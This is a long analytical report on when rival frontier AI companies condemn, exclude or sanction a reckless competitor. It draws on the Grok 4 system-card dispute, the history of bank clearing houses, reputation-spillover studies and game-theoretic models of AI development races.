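# When rival AI firms police or ostracize a reckless competitor

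## What does it mean for competitors to police or ostracize a firm?

Firms sometimes criticize, punish or shut out a competitor whose conduct they consider dangerous. New York's banks did this in the nineteenth century through a club that could expel its members. Staff at artificial intelligence companies have done a much milder version online. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a model called Grok 4 without a system card, the report on safety tests that developers customarily publish with a new model. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks, who does similar work at Anthropic, called it "reckless", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post because he worked at a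 competitor.

The hesitation was reasonable, because people at rival firms are often best placed to notice that a company is cutting corners, but their employers gain if customers leave the company they accuse.

In this episode, OpenAI and Anthropic were incumbents, or established firms, and xAI, founded in 2023, was an entrant, a firm that has recently joined an industry or is trying to. Publishing a system card was an industry norm, a practice that most firms in an industry follow and expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. A sanction is any penalty that firms impose on another for breaking a norm. Condemnation, which is all Barak and Marks did, is public criticism of a firm by its competitors or their staff, with no other penalty. Exclusion goes further by denying the firm membership, supplies, data, services or access to a market. Exclusion by many firms is ostracism.

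### The means, in order of force

Competitors have five main ways to put pressure on a firm, running roughly from the gentlest to the harshest.

1. A private word. Anyone can have one: an engineer who knows an engineer at the other firm, a chief executive, the staff of a trade association. It costs little and spares the offender embarrassment, so it is easy to accept and also easy to ignore. The large AI developers have a formal version. Every member of their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, signed a pact in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By February 2026 members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The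 channel runs between members, which makes it a poor way to warn a firm outside.

2. Public condemnation. Individual staff can do this, and so can a firm in its own name or a trade association. An employee's post carries less weight than a company statement, though it is also harder to dismiss as corporate strategy. Either one hurts only if customers, investors, recruits or legislators care about it.

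3. Refusal to supply. This is open to a supplier or a platform, meaning a firm that controls something the target needs, such as chips, cloud computing, data or a place in an app store. A competitor can use it only if it happens to be one of those as well.

4. Refusal or loss of membership. A trade association or similar club imposes this, and incumbents usually control the door. The conditions for joining can be about safety. Applicants to the Forum must show that they have review processes that could delay or suspend a model's release, and must publish guidelines for evaluating risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. In mid-2025 that page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, without xAI. A missing name does not prove a refusal, since a firm may never have applied. When Nvidia and more than thirty other companies formed a security alliance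 in July 2026, after a breach by OpenAI's agents, the absentees were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as Uko reported in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

5. Lobbying for a law that binds the offender. Firms and trade associations can both do this. It is slow, and it is the only one of the five that reaches a company with no need of its rivals' goodwill or services. It is also an old habit. Professional associations and other producer groups often complain that a lower-quality competitor is damaging their reputation and that someone should regulate it, as Evans and Guinnane observed in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (2005).

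The order is approximate. Expulsion ranks above losing a supplier because, in its strong form, every member stops dealing with the firm at once. But expulsion from a club that mostly holds workshops hurts less than losing the only available supplier of chips.

### Why one firm's conduct is its rivals' business

Outsiders often cannot tell the firms in an industry apart, so they judge them together. The firms therefore share a reputation, which management scholars call a reputation commons, by analogy with a common pasture that any one user can ruin. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in 1989, an executive at Amoco, a different oil company, complained that outsiders had "painted [us] with the same brush" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008).

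Spillover is the harm that one firm's failure does to other firms in its industry. When some spinach turned out to be contaminated, sales of all salad products fell, including those of growers with clean fields. Barnett and King cite earlier research on drug recalls in which one company's recall lowered the share prices of fifty rivals by about 1 percent. The same research found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost even more than the company that issued the recall.

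Spillover gives incumbents a reason to police the offender, by trying to make it behave better, or to ostracize it, by trying to persuade everyone else that it is a different sort of company. Ostracism appeals to them because a firm easily improves its own reputation by comparison with a worse one, as Yue and Ingram note in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*. Condemnation can serve either purpose, so outsiders can't easily tell which one a firm is pursuing.

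Free-riding, or enjoying a benefit that others provide, hinders both policing and ostracism. The New York Clearing House Association, which the city's banks founded in 1853 to settle payments among themselves, at first pooled its members' reserves to get through panics. Careful banks got no reward for contributing, while adventurous ones could take bigger risks knowing that the pool was there. Punishing a rule-breaker creates the same problem. The firm that does it takes on the quarrel, the legal risk and perhaps lost sales, while every other firm shares the better reputation that follows.

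The Clearing House relied on self-regulation, meaning rules that firms in an industry set and enforce on themselves. From the 1870s it stopped pooling reserves. In a panic it issued loan certificates that banks could use among themselves in place of cash. Borrowing banks paid the lending banks 6 to 10 percent interest, which rewarded careful banks and discouraged others from borrowing lightly. Members reported their financial condition every week, and the association could audit their books at any time. It suspended or expelled banks that refused to share the burden in a crisis. Yue and Ingram report that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56 percent, after accounting for differences between banks that joined and those that did not.

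This is about the best result on record, and the banks had the unusual advantage of being fifty or sixty firms in one city, all able to value one another's assets. Other programs began as a response to a bad reputation. One is the chemical industry's Responsible Care, which *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) traces to poor public opinion of the industry. A voluntary program also risks adverse selection, meaning that it tends to attract the firms that most need its good name. A deeper problem, which Yue and Ingram point out, is that a reputation can recover without any change in conduct, whereas a fishery recovers only if boats catch fewer fish.

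### The frontier AI companies and the norms they profess

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, counts a model as frontier for membership purposes if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months (*Our mission*), so a firm can trail the leader somewhat and still qualify. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from France. By October 2026 xAI was using the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, as in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

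These companies profess three main safety norms, and they keep them unevenly.

System cards, the reports developers publish about new models, are the most familiar example. Several leading developers promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish them for major new models. xAI did not join that pledge, but it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the May 2024 Seoul summit, which include openness about a model's capabilities and risk assessments, as Nolan recounted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their system cards.

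In a published safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Of the nine companies in the July 2026 index, five had published a framework. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had not, although METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu) among the Seoul signatories. Five of nine is barely enough to call the practice a norm. In California, Senate Bill 53 makes publishing a framework a legal duty for large frontier developers.

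A company can have a safety framework that isn't strict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to check whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

The third norm is testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do far more of it than the other developers, but even these three seldom let a genuinely independent party review the results, according to the Future of Life Institute, which used evidence up to early June 2026. Outside access has grown in one respect. By May 2026, five major developers, including xAI, were voluntarily giving CAISI, a US government testing center, access to models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

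The institute found that four leading firms, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause by themselves if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic weakened its pledge in version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*. If firms' pledges lapse whenever a rival ignores the danger, a single reckless developer can loosen the restraints on everybody. That gives incumbents more reason to rein it in, but also an excuse for not restraining themselves.

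Not everyone accepts the index as a fair measure. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to download and adapt, and that it is also dangerous for a few firms to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Mistral came last in the index and so has a motive to criticize it, but it is still fair to ask who wrote the norm that an accused firm has broken.

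### Four tests

Firms that punish a rival will usually say that safety is the reason. Four questions help to separate real restraint from reputation management.

1. Did the target change conduct that bears on risk? A new document, a new committee or an apology may leave the product as it was. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered the critics of Grok 4 by saying that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, though it gave no details of the results. If so, a system card would have told outsiders something useful without making the model any safer.

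2. Are the accusers bound by the same standard? The best evidence is a rule that somebody can enforce against them. A pledge that they can rewrite at will is weaker evidence, and a pledge that they have recently rewritten is weaker still.

3. Did acting cost them anything? A social media post costs an AI company almost nothing. Turning away a paying customer costs revenue. Exclusion can even turn a profit, because it removes a competitor, and firms know this about one another. After investigators found a sweatshop in El Monte, California, in 1995, some clothing companies proposed an alliance against such workshops, and it came to nothing because their competitors suspected "backroom competition".

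4. Was similar conduct by insiders treated alike? Marks conceded in July 2025 that Google and OpenAI "have issues" of their own, then argued that they had at least done some testing and written it up. That may be a fair distinction between a late report and a missing one. The Clearing House did worse on this count. It kept out the trust companies, which competed with its members for deposits, and refused to help them in the panic of 1907, and the crisis deepened.

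A case can do well on the first question and badly on the other three, or the reverse, because the first is about effects and the others are mostly about motive and fairness. For example, incumbents can make a rival safer while acting from self-interest and giving up nothing, or they can make a real sacrifice that has no effect.

Even when the target clearly changes its conduct, its rivals may not be the cause. Courts, customers and regulators often act in the same months, and successful industry programs tend to rely on pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of government regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. Barnett and King warn against inferring what an institution does from the problem it might solve instead of comparing conditions before and after it appeared. Even that comparison can mislead when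 several pressures arrive together. For example, five AI companies, including xAI, published or expanded their safety frameworks in the period before the July 2026 index. Their competitors had been calling for such documents, but legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were also approaching.

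## When does it pay a company to act against a reckless rival?

A company that dislikes a rival's conduct can leave it alone, which is free, or do something about it, which isn't. Suppose that the company cares only about profit. Then it gains from acting if:

(fall in accident probability × its own loss from an accident) + customers or favor won by acting > cost of acting + expected retaliation

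The fall in probability includes only the part that this company's action causes. If regulators and newspapers are already putting pressure on the rival, one more critic may change nothing. The action can even raise the probability, because a firm that its competitors shut out may lose the safety information they share, or run short of money and start to rush.

The loss is what the company itself would suffer if the rival had an accident, such as lost sales, a lower share price, or a new law that binds every firm. Spillover usually makes this loss positive. But if customers can tell the firms apart, they may leave the one that had the accident and buy from a safer one. The safer firm then gains from the accident, so its loss is negative. If a company would gain business worth 50 from a rival's accident, a sanction that makes the accident two percentage points less likely has an expected cost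 of 1, plus the cost of the sanction itself. That company has no financial reason to spend money on preventing an accident, even if nobody there hopes for one.

Acting against a reckless rival can also win a company customers, recruits, investors and friendly legislators. These gains should be counted separately because they come whether or not an accident ever happens. They depend on people hearing about the action, so a private warning doesn't produce them.

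Acting may take only an afternoon to draft a statement, or it may require a supplier to give up revenue by turning a customer away. Expected retaliation is the chance that the target retaliates, multiplied by the damage it would do, for example by suing or by publicizing the accuser's own failures.

### A worked example

Suppose four incumbents would each lose 100 if a reckless entrant had an accident, and the chance of an accident is 10 percent. A sanction would cost 5 in total and cut the chance to 8 percent, and the entrant can't retaliate. The sanction lowers each incumbent's expected loss by 2 (2 percent of 100), so none of them will pay 5 to impose it alone. It lowers their combined expected loss by 8, so they should impose it together.

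If acting also wins a firm customers worth 6, that gain alone exceeds the cost, so the firm will act even if the sanction doesn't reduce risk.

| What the sanction does | Net gain to the firm that acts | Gain to the other three | Will one firm act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk, wins no customers | 2 − 5 = −3 | 6 | No |
| Cuts no risk, wins customers worth 6 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 at best | Yes |
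| Cuts the risk and wins customers worth 6 | 2 + 6 − 5 = 3 | 6, less any customers they lose | Yes |

Profitable sanctions are therefore not always useful ones, though the two overlap in the bottom row, where a firm makes the entrant safer because it profits from being seen to try. An outsider would struggle to tell that case from the one above it, since the press statement and the flow of customers could be identical. The entrant at least loses business if the customers were its own, but if they came from another incumbent, the firm has spent 5 to take 6 from that incumbent.

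The four firms could split the cost of the useful sanction, each paying 1.25 to gain 2. But any one of them would do better to let the other three pay 1.67 each and gain 2 without paying. Only one firm can free-ride this way, because two firms wouldn't pay 2.50 each to gain 2. Each of the three payers therefore has a reason to stay, since it knows the effort would collapse if it left. Lenox cites a similar model by Segerson and Dawson, in which some firms put up with free-riders because they fear that regulation would cost them more if the voluntary effort failed.

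The relative sizes of the firms also matter. If one incumbent would lose 280 and the other three 40 each, the total at stake is still 400, but the large firm gains 5.6 from the cut in risk, so it will pay the full cost of 5 to act alone. An industry with one dominant company may therefore get more policing than one whose companies are all the same size.

Even if the four incumbents act together, they will do too little, because they count only their own losses. Suppose an accident would also cost everyone else 1,000. Cutting the risk by two percentage points is then worth 20 to everyone else and 8 to the incumbents. A sanction that achieved this at a cost of 15 would be worthwhile overall, but the incumbents would not pay 15 to gain 8.

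### Shared reputation and its two remedies

Whether an accident at one firm harms the others depends largely on what outsiders can see. King, Lenox and Barnett set out the theory in a 2002 book chapter, *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*. As Barnett and King summarize it, firms have no shared reputation to protect if outsiders can judge them separately.

Lenox separates two abilities: judging how well a firm performs, and telling it apart from its competitors. Outsiders with both can punish the culprit and reward the careful firm, while those with neither tend to target large, visible companies. Protesters went after Nike and Starbucks over working conditions at their suppliers, though conditions were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers, and in some cases better. The US government couldn't establish which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so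 it charged all chemical producers a fee toward the cleanup.

Outsiders may also treat firms alike even when they could tell them apart. Barnett and King note that a single policy for a whole industry is easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption. So a company with an excellent reputation can still lose heavily from a rival's accident if the accident leads to a law.

In the theory, incumbents have two remedies. They can raise everyone's conduct so that fewer accidents happen, or they can help outsiders tell firms apart so that an accident at one firm no longer hurts the rest. In the worked example, the entrant has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would lose the incumbent 100, so the incumbent's expected loss is 10. Making the entrant safer, with an 8 percent chance of an accident, reduces the expected loss to 8. A publicity campaign has the same effect if it shifts enough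 of the blame that the incumbent would lose 80 instead of 100. The incumbent should be indifferent between the two, but the entrant's neighbors should prefer a safer entrant, because the campaign leaves their risk of an accident at 10 percent.

The remedies also interfere with each other. The more a firm separates its reputation from the entrant's, the less it gains by making the entrant safer, and it gains nothing once the entrant's recklessness no longer causes it any loss.

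Helping outsiders tell firms apart can still improve conduct indirectly, since an entrant that loses customers to safer firms has a reason to become safer. But outsiders need a signal they can trust. According to Barnett and King, membership in an industry program provides that signal only if joining is too burdensome for worse firms but still worthwhile for better ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members comply, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms, for example by buying or boycotting their products.

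Condemnation is a poor signal of a company's own care, because a reckless company can denounce a competitor as easily as a careful one can. Disclosure by a single careful firm is not much better. Lenox argues that outsiders can make little use of one firm's figures unless its competitors publish comparable ones. Activists may even target the firm that published, because it has given them something to examine.

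### What a scandal costs the innocent

Ivana Naumovska of the business school INSEAD and Dovev Lavie of Bocconi University measured how a scandal at one firm affects its competitors. They studied roughly 240 publicly traded American software companies between 1991 and 2001. In that period the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, took action 16 times against firms in the industry for misrepresenting their finances. Naumovska and Lavie compared share returns over three days, starting the day before each announcement, with the returns they would otherwise have expected.

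The accused firms lost 30.8 percent on average and their peers lost 2.0 percent, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*. That came to $447 million for an accused firm and $78 million for a peer. Each accused firm had about 76 peers, so together the peers probably lost more than ten times as much as the accused firm.

Some firms gained even though the average firm lost. Naumovska and Lavie sorted the industry's products into 464 functions and scored how far each firm's range overlapped with that of the accused, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Up to a point, firms with more overlap lost more, and a firm at 0.59 lost about half a percentage point more than one at the average of 0.26. But firms above about 0.9 gained. Five or six close competitors gained from each scandal because they were best placed to take the accused firm's customers.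 When the German payments company Wirecard turned out to be missing billions in 2020, shares in two American rivals, Green Dot and Paysign, rose immediately.

*Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that when a firm was accused of fraud, its rivals gained in industries with little competition but lost in competitive ones. The harm grew with the severity of the accusation and was greater for opaque rivals, whose workings are hard for outsiders to see. That suggests a selfish reason to be transparent, since a firm that is already open to outsiders may suffer less when a competitor disgraces itself.

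Accounting fraud is an imperfect stand-in for dangerous conduct because it doesn't show whether a rival's product will hurt anyone. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Still, there is similar evidence of spillover from physical accidents. Barnett and King cite research showing that shares in American electric utilities fell after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They also cite an estimate that makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after someone fatally tampered with Tylenol, a painkiller. Tylenol's maker was itself a victim, so an industry can suffer even when none of its firms has been reckless.

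Competitors' ruin can help or hurt the surviving companies, and brewing shows both effects. Yue and Ingram describe research on the state prohibition laws that preceded the national ban on alcohol in the United States. When one state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in the states next door. When too many neighboring states did so, the number of local breweries fell, because the trade itself had begun to look illegitimate.

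Something similar may be true in frontier AI. The leading companies sell close substitutes, so an embarrassing failure at one could well send its customers to the others. A disaster that made legislators restrict the whole technology would hurt all of them. If so, the leading companies have a financial reason to prevent a rival's worst accidents and little reason to prevent its lesser ones. But the probability of the worst accidents is the hardest to estimate, so it is hard for anyone inside a company to justify spending money to reduce it.

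### Motives beyond the accident itself

Incumbents may act against a reckless rival to show legislators that they can police their own industry, hoping to avoid stricter or clumsier rules from outside. Lenox calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure on firms to regulate themselves.

The wish to avoid regulation can lead companies to show real restraint, because legislators may check whether anything has changed, but it can also lead them only to appear restrained. Barnett and King point out that an industry association can lower the threat of regulation without improving anyone's conduct, by coordinating its members' lobbying or paying for television advertisements. In such a campaign, the association can use a notorious rival to argue that the problem lies with one firm. But the argument can backfire, because legislators may see a firm that ignores its industry's norms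 as evidence that voluntary norms don't work.

Other incumbents want regulation because it would hurt their rivals more than themselves. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a new testing requirement adds $3 per unit to an entrant's costs but only $1 to an incumbent's, because the incumbent already has a laboratory. If the market price then rises by $2, the incumbent earns $1 more per unit and the entrant earns $1 less, so the incumbent comes out ahead if its sales hold up. It can truthfully tell legislators that the rule binds it too and costs it money, but this does not prove that it is acting in good faith.

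Lenox reports that some antitrust experts suspect leading firms use self-regulation to force out cheaper competitors. He also mentions a proposal to let chemical companies that join a safety program charge outsiders more for ingredients. Many chemical companies buy from one another, so the threat would be serious. Depending on who sets the price, the extra charge could push a polluting firm to clean up or drive a lower-priced competitor out of business.

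A rule that raises a rival's costs isn't necessarily a bad rule. Safety costs money, and a firm that has skipped it will pay more to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require AI developers to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit outside evaluators to work inside the company. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. Such a law would cost a company less to obey if it had started early. But a company that sincerely believed in the principles would also start early, so the head start doesn't show whether its motive is belief or commercial advantage. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would make the products safer.

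Conviction also matters, since companies don't always care only about profit. Lenox doubts that purely altruistic managers last long, because shareholders replace them or cheaper competitors beat them. He makes an exception for private companies with a few owners who are willing to give up some profit. Employees have more freedom in one respect. A researcher needs nobody's approval to believe a rival is reckless, though an employer may disapprove of them saying so online.

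Recruits may have more influence than either. Amodei writes that many people who join Anthropic do so because of some responsible practice it is known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this process a "Race to the Top".

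This approach easily satisfies the inequality. Anthropic only has to adopt the practice to send the message, and the target can hardly retaliate against a job candidate for explaining a decision. The rival also has evidence for the message, because it has just lost someone it wanted. If the rival copies the practice, its conduct improves, whereas a public attack might only have improved Anthropic's relative standing. Copying also removes Anthropic's advantage, so Anthropic needs another practice to attract the next recruits, which is presumably why he calls it a race.

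Amodei has a stake in the matter, however, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that became interested in them. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. The pressure applies only to firms that want the same recruits. It will have little effect on a reckless company that can hire capable people who don't mind recklessness, and such a company may become more reckless if everyone likely to object goes to work elsewhere. Amodei also acknowledges that the leading company influences the others most, but that by staying in the lead it speeds up the whole field.

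### Reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious reason for a company not to accuse a reckless rival is its own poor record. An accusation prompts people to compare the two companies, so one that has weakened its own promise to pause dangerous work has little to gain from a public argument about promises. Even a good record may not protect the accuser. Yue and Ingram cite research suggesting that activists prefer to target responsible firms because these are more likely to give in, so announcing high standards can attract pressure.

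A company that acts against a rival also risks retaliation. The expected harm depends on how much the target knows about the accuser and how much damage it can do. A small company facing a large one may reasonably leave the matter to somebody else. If every company reasons this way, none will act, even though all of them disapprove of the target. The first accuser also risks more than the fifth, since the target can't easily sue or undercut everybody. Firms that would all join a campaign may therefore each wait for another to start it.

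Chemical companies that buy from one another can put pressure on a reckless firm by threatening to stop trading with it, but a supplier that follows through loses a customer and perhaps a source of its own materials. The more the two companies depend on each other, the more this would hurt both.

The fear of drawing attention to a shared risk seems most specific to new technologies. A company that warns the public about a rival's product may make people worry about the whole category. Barnett and King quote the psychologist Paul Slovic and a colleague on why some accidents alarm people more than others. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small incident at a nuclear waste repository or a genetic engineering laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of disasters to come.

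Artificial intelligence is surely like the laboratory in this respect. That makes spillover from an accident larger, which gives a company more reason to act. It also makes public warnings more dangerous to the company that gives them, so there is a case for acting in private. But Barnett and King suggest that outsiders react less strongly to an accident when they already understood the danger, so a company that says nothing now may be hurt more by a later accident.

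Competition also makes firms focus on the short term. Yue and Ingram observe that firms unsure of surviving the next year won't invest in a reputation that takes several years to build. Frontier AI companies, which have to raise billions and release a new model every few months, are not well placed to plan that far ahead.

### Where action is most and least likely

The New York clearing house made borrowers pay for help, and it could audit and expel its members. Yue and Ingram attribute its success to those powers and to three conditions: the banks had cooperated before; they belonged to a close community, where cheating was easier to spot and had worse consequences for the cheater; and they had more freedom than antitrust law and a stronger government later allowed.

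Costly sanctions are most likely where these conditions hold and a few firms, or a single very large one, would lose heavily if the target had an accident. The target must also need something those firms control. Otherwise, no amount of spending on sanctions will change the probability of an accident.

Condemnation requires much less. A company is most tempted to condemn a rival when it sells a close substitute, has a visibly better record on the disputed issue, and wants customers or recruits who care about that issue. This incentive doesn't depend on the rival changing its behavior. Frontier AI companies often meet these conditions. They also have a fairly close-knit community but no equivalent of the clearing house's audits, so their incentives favor public criticism over more demanding action.

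Firms are least likely to act against a rival for a fault they share. If every incumbent skips the same safety test, none can accuse an entrant of skipping it without inviting the same charge, and none can win customers by pointing it out. Incumbents would have good commercial reasons to say nothing even if the danger were as great as any they do complain about.

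## What do models and experiments show about punishment and expulsion?

So far, this report has treated the reckless firm's chance of an accident as a fixed number that a sanction either lowers or leaves alone. In a technology race, that chance also depends on its competitors, because a firm that skips safety work moves faster and may tempt others to skip it too. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models and laboratory games that people play for money. No companies took part, so the results are more useful for identifying what punishment depends on than for predicting what a real company would do.

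### A race between careful and reckless developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled teams racing to dominate some field of AI. In the simplest version there are two teams, and each either follows safety precautions throughout or ignores them throughout. These are the parameters, with typical values from the group's papers:

- W, the number of development steps needed to finish: 100.
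- B, the prize for finishing first: 10,000. Teams that tie split it.
- s, the speed of a reckless team compared with a safe one: 1.5, so it finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100.
- b, the sales available in each round: 4. The teams share them in proportion to their speed.
- c, the cost of safety work in each round: 1.
- p, the probability that a team that always cuts corners has a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

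If p is 0.6, the teams earn these amounts per round on average:

| | Against a safe rival | Against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | B/2W + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Reckless team | (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 61 | (1 − p) × (sB/2W + b/2) = 30.8 |

Two safe teams get 5,000 each over 100 rounds, or 50 per round, plus 1 from sales after paying for safety. A reckless team that beats a safe one collects the whole prize in 67 rounds, or 150 per round, plus 2.4 from sales. Disasters reduce its average earnings to 40 percent of that total, or 61 per round, which is still more than the 51 each safe team earns. A team earns more by being reckless whatever its rival does, but two reckless teams earn much less than two safe ones.

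Han and colleagues then imagine a population of such teams that copy whoever earns more. Safety tends to spread if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or reckless. When the prize is large, this happens if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 here. Two safe teams earn more than two reckless ones at a much lower risk, when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. The paper calls the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, because teams there drift toward recklessness even though they would all be better off safe. With five teams the upper boundary rises to 0.94, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless team, and that team wins.

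Matching a reckless rival doesn't help, because a team that starts out safe and then copies its opponent falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

Losing customers also barely hurts a reckless team in the model. Han and colleagues included a chance that outsiders discover a team's recklessness and refuse to buy its product that round. If they discover it every time, the reckless team in the table loses all its sales, but its earnings against a safe rival fall only from 61 to 60, because nearly everything it earns comes from the prize. In this model, then, public condemnation would do little to deter recklessness if it works by driving customers away. But the model leaves out how teams fund their work, and a real AI company that lost every customer would have to persuade investors to keep paying for its chips.

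In a very long race, by contrast, sales matter more than a distant prize, and safe teams usually prevail without help unless disasters are unlikely and nobody is watching.

### Adding punishment and reward

A later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), lets safe teams punish a rival that cuts corners. Punishment slows the rival down in the following rounds, but it also slows down the punisher. The paper's examples include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to collaborate.

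Suppose punishing cuts both teams' speeds by 1.125. The reckless team drops from 1.5 to 0.375, and the punisher, which was moving at 1, makes no progress. The reckless team still wins, but it needs about 264 rounds instead of 67. With p at 0.6, its earnings fall from 61 per round to about 17, while the punisher loses about 1 per round. Punishers can still spread through the population, because they earn 51 against one another and reckless teams now do badly against them. The risk above which safety tends to win falls from 0.78 to a little under 0.6. If punishment is harsh enough to stop both teams, safety wins throughout the dilemma zone.

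A punisher therefore does badly in every race against a reckless team, and its strategy succeeds only because other teams compare results across many races and copy it. Frontier AI has a handful of companies in what may be a single race. If one of them stopped its own research to hold back a rival, its strategy could spread only if others survived that race and copied it.

Safe teams can also free-ride on those that punish. When no reckless team is around, a safe team that never punishes earns the same as one that does, so nothing keeps punishers common. Once punishers become rare, reckless teams return, and the cycle starts again.

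Punishment causes a different problem when it slows the punisher a little and the target a lot. If it reduces the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.9 and the target's from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher wins the race. A safe team would then gain by punishing a reckless one even if disasters were very unlikely. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because two reckless teams earn more than two safe ones when the risk of disaster is below 0.33, and punishment stops them from doing so. In their model, only safe teams can punish and only reckless teams can be punished. A real company with this ability would gain by punishing any competitor, and it would have a say in who counted as reckless.

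However, the claim that punishment suppresses harmless innovation depends on how the model counts earnings. It averages them per round, so a prize won in two-thirds of the time is worth one and a half times as much. Per race, two safe teams earn 5,100 each. Two reckless teams would earn 5,133 each if they never had a disaster, so a 1 percent risk is enough to make safety the better choice for both. Averaging per round makes sense if a team can start another equally valuable race as soon as it finishes, but less sense if the prize can be won only once. The earnings also exclude harm to the public, and including it would further shrink the range of risks in which cutting corners is harmless.

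Han and colleagues also tried rewards. A rewarding team gives up some speed to help another safe team go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help adds 0.5 more to the recipient's speed than it takes from the giver's, the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.67. Rewards need to be efficient in this way, whereas punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. But rewards don't discourage recklessness where the risk is low, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They favor punishment when the danger is known to be high. Teams that give rewards stay rare because teams that accept rewards without giving any do better.

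### Newer work on the race

The reckless teams in these models keep cutting corners however much a rival slows them, and behavior changes only when the next generation imitates other strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in the developers' place. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe development was again 1.5 times as fast. A player who won after cutting corners in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game.

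Players were no safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis. The opponent's previous move mattered more. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent.

Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to cut corners, though the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Among pairs in which both players had just played safe, the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. All these findings come from exploratory analysis of 338 people, and the game contained no punishment. Still, the findings suggest that punishment could backfire, because slowing a reckless firm puts it behind and it may then take bigger risks to catch up.

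In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found that when language models played the same game with two to five players, behavior varied greatly between models. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race, and relabeling the choices could change their play. These simulations are a poor guide to what companies would do.

A more basic change is to let a disaster ruin everybody. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, keeping pace with safety research raises them by 10 percent, and being ahead of it carries a constant risk of disaster. Both firms then do better by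 holding back if that risk exceeds roughly 10 percent a year.

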